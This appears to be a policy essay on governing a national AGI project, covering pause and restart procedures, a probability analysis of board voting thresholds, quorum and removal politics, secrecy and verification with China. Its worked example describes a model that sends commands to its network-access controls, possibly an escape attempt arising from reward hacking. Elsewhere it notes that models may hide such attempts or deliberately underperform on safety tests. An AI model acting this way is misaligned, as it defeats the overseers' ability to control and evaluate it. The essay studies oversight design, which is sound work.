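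The rules for restarting work after a pause need clearer drafting. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to resolve most concerns below board level, but if every restart required a safety case and a board vote, a false alarm could stop work for weeks. The law could let the audit and risk teams end a pause in its first few hours if both signed a statement explaining the false alarm. After that, only the board could end it. A halt ordered by the President for diplomatic reasons would need a different rule, since a safety case for the model would have little to do with those reasons.

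### One alarm, from the engineer to the board

Suppose an engineer notices at 2 a.m. that a model in training has sent commands to the software that controls its network access. She can't tell whether this is a bug or an attempt to get out. She calls the point of contact, who stops the run ten minutes later. The project has a recent saved copy of the model, so it loses time but little work.

By 3.10 a.m. the engineer has sent a short justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams. They find two similar commands from the previous week, judge the threat credible and extend the pause. At 7 a.m. an emergency message reaches the board and a designated senior official. Hastings-Woodhouse would base this channel on CRITIC, the system US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine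 and a half hours to less than one.

If the engineer's manager had told her to forget about the commands, she could have used a dissent channel. Three experts, ideally from outside her chain of command, would have ruled on her complaint. A colleague could have presented it for her to keep her anonymous, and she could have appealed the decision.

Over the next three weeks, her colleagues find that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks quickly, which outside files would have helped it do. They block the route, change the reward and write a safety case. The risk monitoring team separately estimates the chance of losing control if training resumes. An auditor points out that the model may only have learned to hide its attempts. Hastings-Woodhouse also sees this danger in hasty fixes.

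The board in this example has nine members, and five vote to resume. She suggests a simple majority for decisions that are less risky and easy to reverse, such as approving a new test, and a larger majority for restarting after a pause or letting staff use a newly trained model. She doesn't specify the size of the board or of the larger majority, but if the rule required six votes, the pause would continue.

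### Five votes or six

An invented example shows what the sixth vote does. Each of the nine members makes the wrong decision with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If a restart would be unsafe, a mistaken member votes for it, and if it would be safe, a mistaken member votes against it. The chance that at least *m* members are wrong is

P(at least *m* wrong) = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to 9

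where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from nine. An unsafe restart passes a five-vote rule if at least five members are wrong. Under a six-vote rule it takes six mistaken members to pass an unsafe restart, but only four to block a safe one.

| Votes needed to restart | Unsafe restart passes | Safe restart blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% |

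Requiring a sixth vote prevents about three-quarters of the unsafe restarts that would otherwise pass, but nearly triples the number of needless delays. If half of all proposed restarts were unsafe, the change would be worthwhile as long as an unsafe restart did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a needless delay. If only one in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe restart would have to do 231 times as much harm. That ratio is easy to believe if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if the worst outcome is a spoiled training run.

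A team that loses a vote can return with better evidence, so an unnecessary delay doesn't have to be permanent. But the team could also return with the same evidence and hope for a different result, much as a company could repeat a safety test until its model passed. The law should therefore require new evidence before another vote.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, as they were for the insiders who reviewed biology and physics experiments. Suppose the nine members come from three research groups, and the three from each group always vote alike because they have the same training. Each member is still wrong 30% of the time. An unsafe restart then passes 21.6% of the time under either the five-vote or the six-vote rule, because both require at least two of the three groups to be wrong.

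Members with different training can still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading report. Suppose that such a report misleads every member in one unsafe case in ten, and that in the rest they err independently, with each member's overall error rate still 30%. Raising the requirement from five votes to six now cuts unsafe restarts only from 12.7% to 10.5%. Even requiring unanimity couldn't bring the figure below 10%, so a second source of evidence would help this board more than a larger majority.

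It also matters whether the board needs the larger majority to proceed or to stop. If it needed six votes to halt an unsafe run, four mistaken members could keep the run going, which would happen 27% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse avoids this by requiring the larger majority to resume, so a divided board leaves the model switched off.

By contrast, under her rule for the first hours, a pause lapses unless someone more senior extends it, so a manager could end a pause by doing nothing. Requiring a signed reason to restart, as well as to extend a pause, would prevent this.

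### Empty seats and missing documents

This kind of appointment can leave a board without a quorum, as has happened at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board fell to two members in January 2025 and lost its quorum, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Another member's term ended in October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member. Around that time, Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40* reported that President Trump had nominated nobody to the board since returning to office. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

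A President who dislikes a board can disable it by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year with fewer than three members, the nuclear board would lose its ability to issue formal safety recommendations. An AGI board would have more protection, because the project would need its permission. If the law required six votes in favour, rather than two-thirds of the members present, a President who left the seats empty would stop the project from training its next large model. To let training go ahead, he would have to fill them with people the Senate approved.

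The President could also dismiss members, probably for any reason. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI board would not have. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote before this ruling and does not discuss dismissal.

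Congress can still set quorums and require large majorities, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If no party could hold more than five of the nine seats, a six-vote requirement would mean the President's party always needed at least one vote from outside it. This would slow decisions, and might prevent them if the members could not work together. Earlier reviews blamed much of the nuclear board's past decline on hostility among its members, although GAO found that the board had since carried out most of the recommended reforms.

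The nuclear board also had trouble getting evidence, which full membership would not have solved. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the Department of Energy's facilities, staff and information. In a letter to Congress, Lee (2026) reported that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of the year. The department had also stopped sending some reports, blacked out parts of others and shut the board's staff out of meetings they used to attend. The board could not review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosive devices from stray current.

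Officials argued that some of the material was still under internal discussion or concerned facilities outside the board's remit. That may be true of individual documents, but the board can't confirm it without seeing them. The dispute was still going on in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the restrictions at a nuclear site in Nevada.

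An AGI board could refuse permission until it received the documents it asked for. This is probably the best argument for giving it binding authority, since a legal right to information is much less useful to a board that cannot delay anything. However, this power would only help with documents that members knew existed. The project would still choose most of the tests, and a model might deliberately perform badly on them to seem harmless.

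Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an audit team to try to show how the project's own safety methods could fail. She suggests putting it under a special inspector general, an official with a legal right to agency records and the power to subpoena information. The board would then have a second source of evidence, although the inspector would also need staff who could run their own tests.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and a foreign rival

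Much of the evidence would be secret, so the board could not rely on publicity as the American reactor committee does. Under the inspector general system, the Defense Department already sends Congress two reports a year and publishes them within 60 days without the sensitive parts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this system could cover the AGI project. The board could also publish the date and result of each vote without revealing what the model could do, so the public would know if the board had approved a restart by a narrow margin.

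Staff who went to Congress would need legal protection. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has tested in court whether existing law covers people who use an official dissent channel, so she wants Congress to settle that too.

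Secrecy would also make it harder to find members. They would need security clearance and thorough knowledge of catastrophic AI risks, and many people with that knowledge might already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from government test agencies and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, but she would draw the audit team from much the same places. A few dozen people who know each other would then be checking each other's work, and they could make the same mistakes, which would make a larger majority less useful. She would add risk managers from other dangerous industries to the audit team, and one or two would be useful on the board as well.

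She warns against choosing members for their general record in machine learning. In a survey she cites, most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they judged the danger. Her advice is sound, but it lets whoever sets the test of expertise influence how the board votes. A President who wanted fewer pauses could choose well-qualified members who think the danger is small.

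The shortage of reviewers would be worse if AI did much of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of models that make development 30 times faster, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up and a board-approved plan for how much authority AI systems may have. The board might then be able to keep up, but if a rival seemed close, the limit would be among the first things officials wanted to relax.

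A single project ends the race between American companies but not the race with China. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have a separate body track rivals, since the people building AGI might overstate a threat to win support for going faster. That body would also plan for theft of the model, a threat of war and an attempt by insiders to use the AI to seize power.

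Her plan for a long American pause is to tell China about it, show evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. A larger lead would make this easier. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that several countries could gain a larger lead by pooling their resources, though more participants would make secrets harder to protect.

China would also want proof that the pause was real. An inspector who visits a data centre can't see whether its chips are training a forbidden model, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to work on chips that could report or refuse forbidden computations. She cites one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and another that development and deployment would take several years.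 The work would have to start well before the board's first long pause, because a rival that can't verify a pause has little reason to match it.
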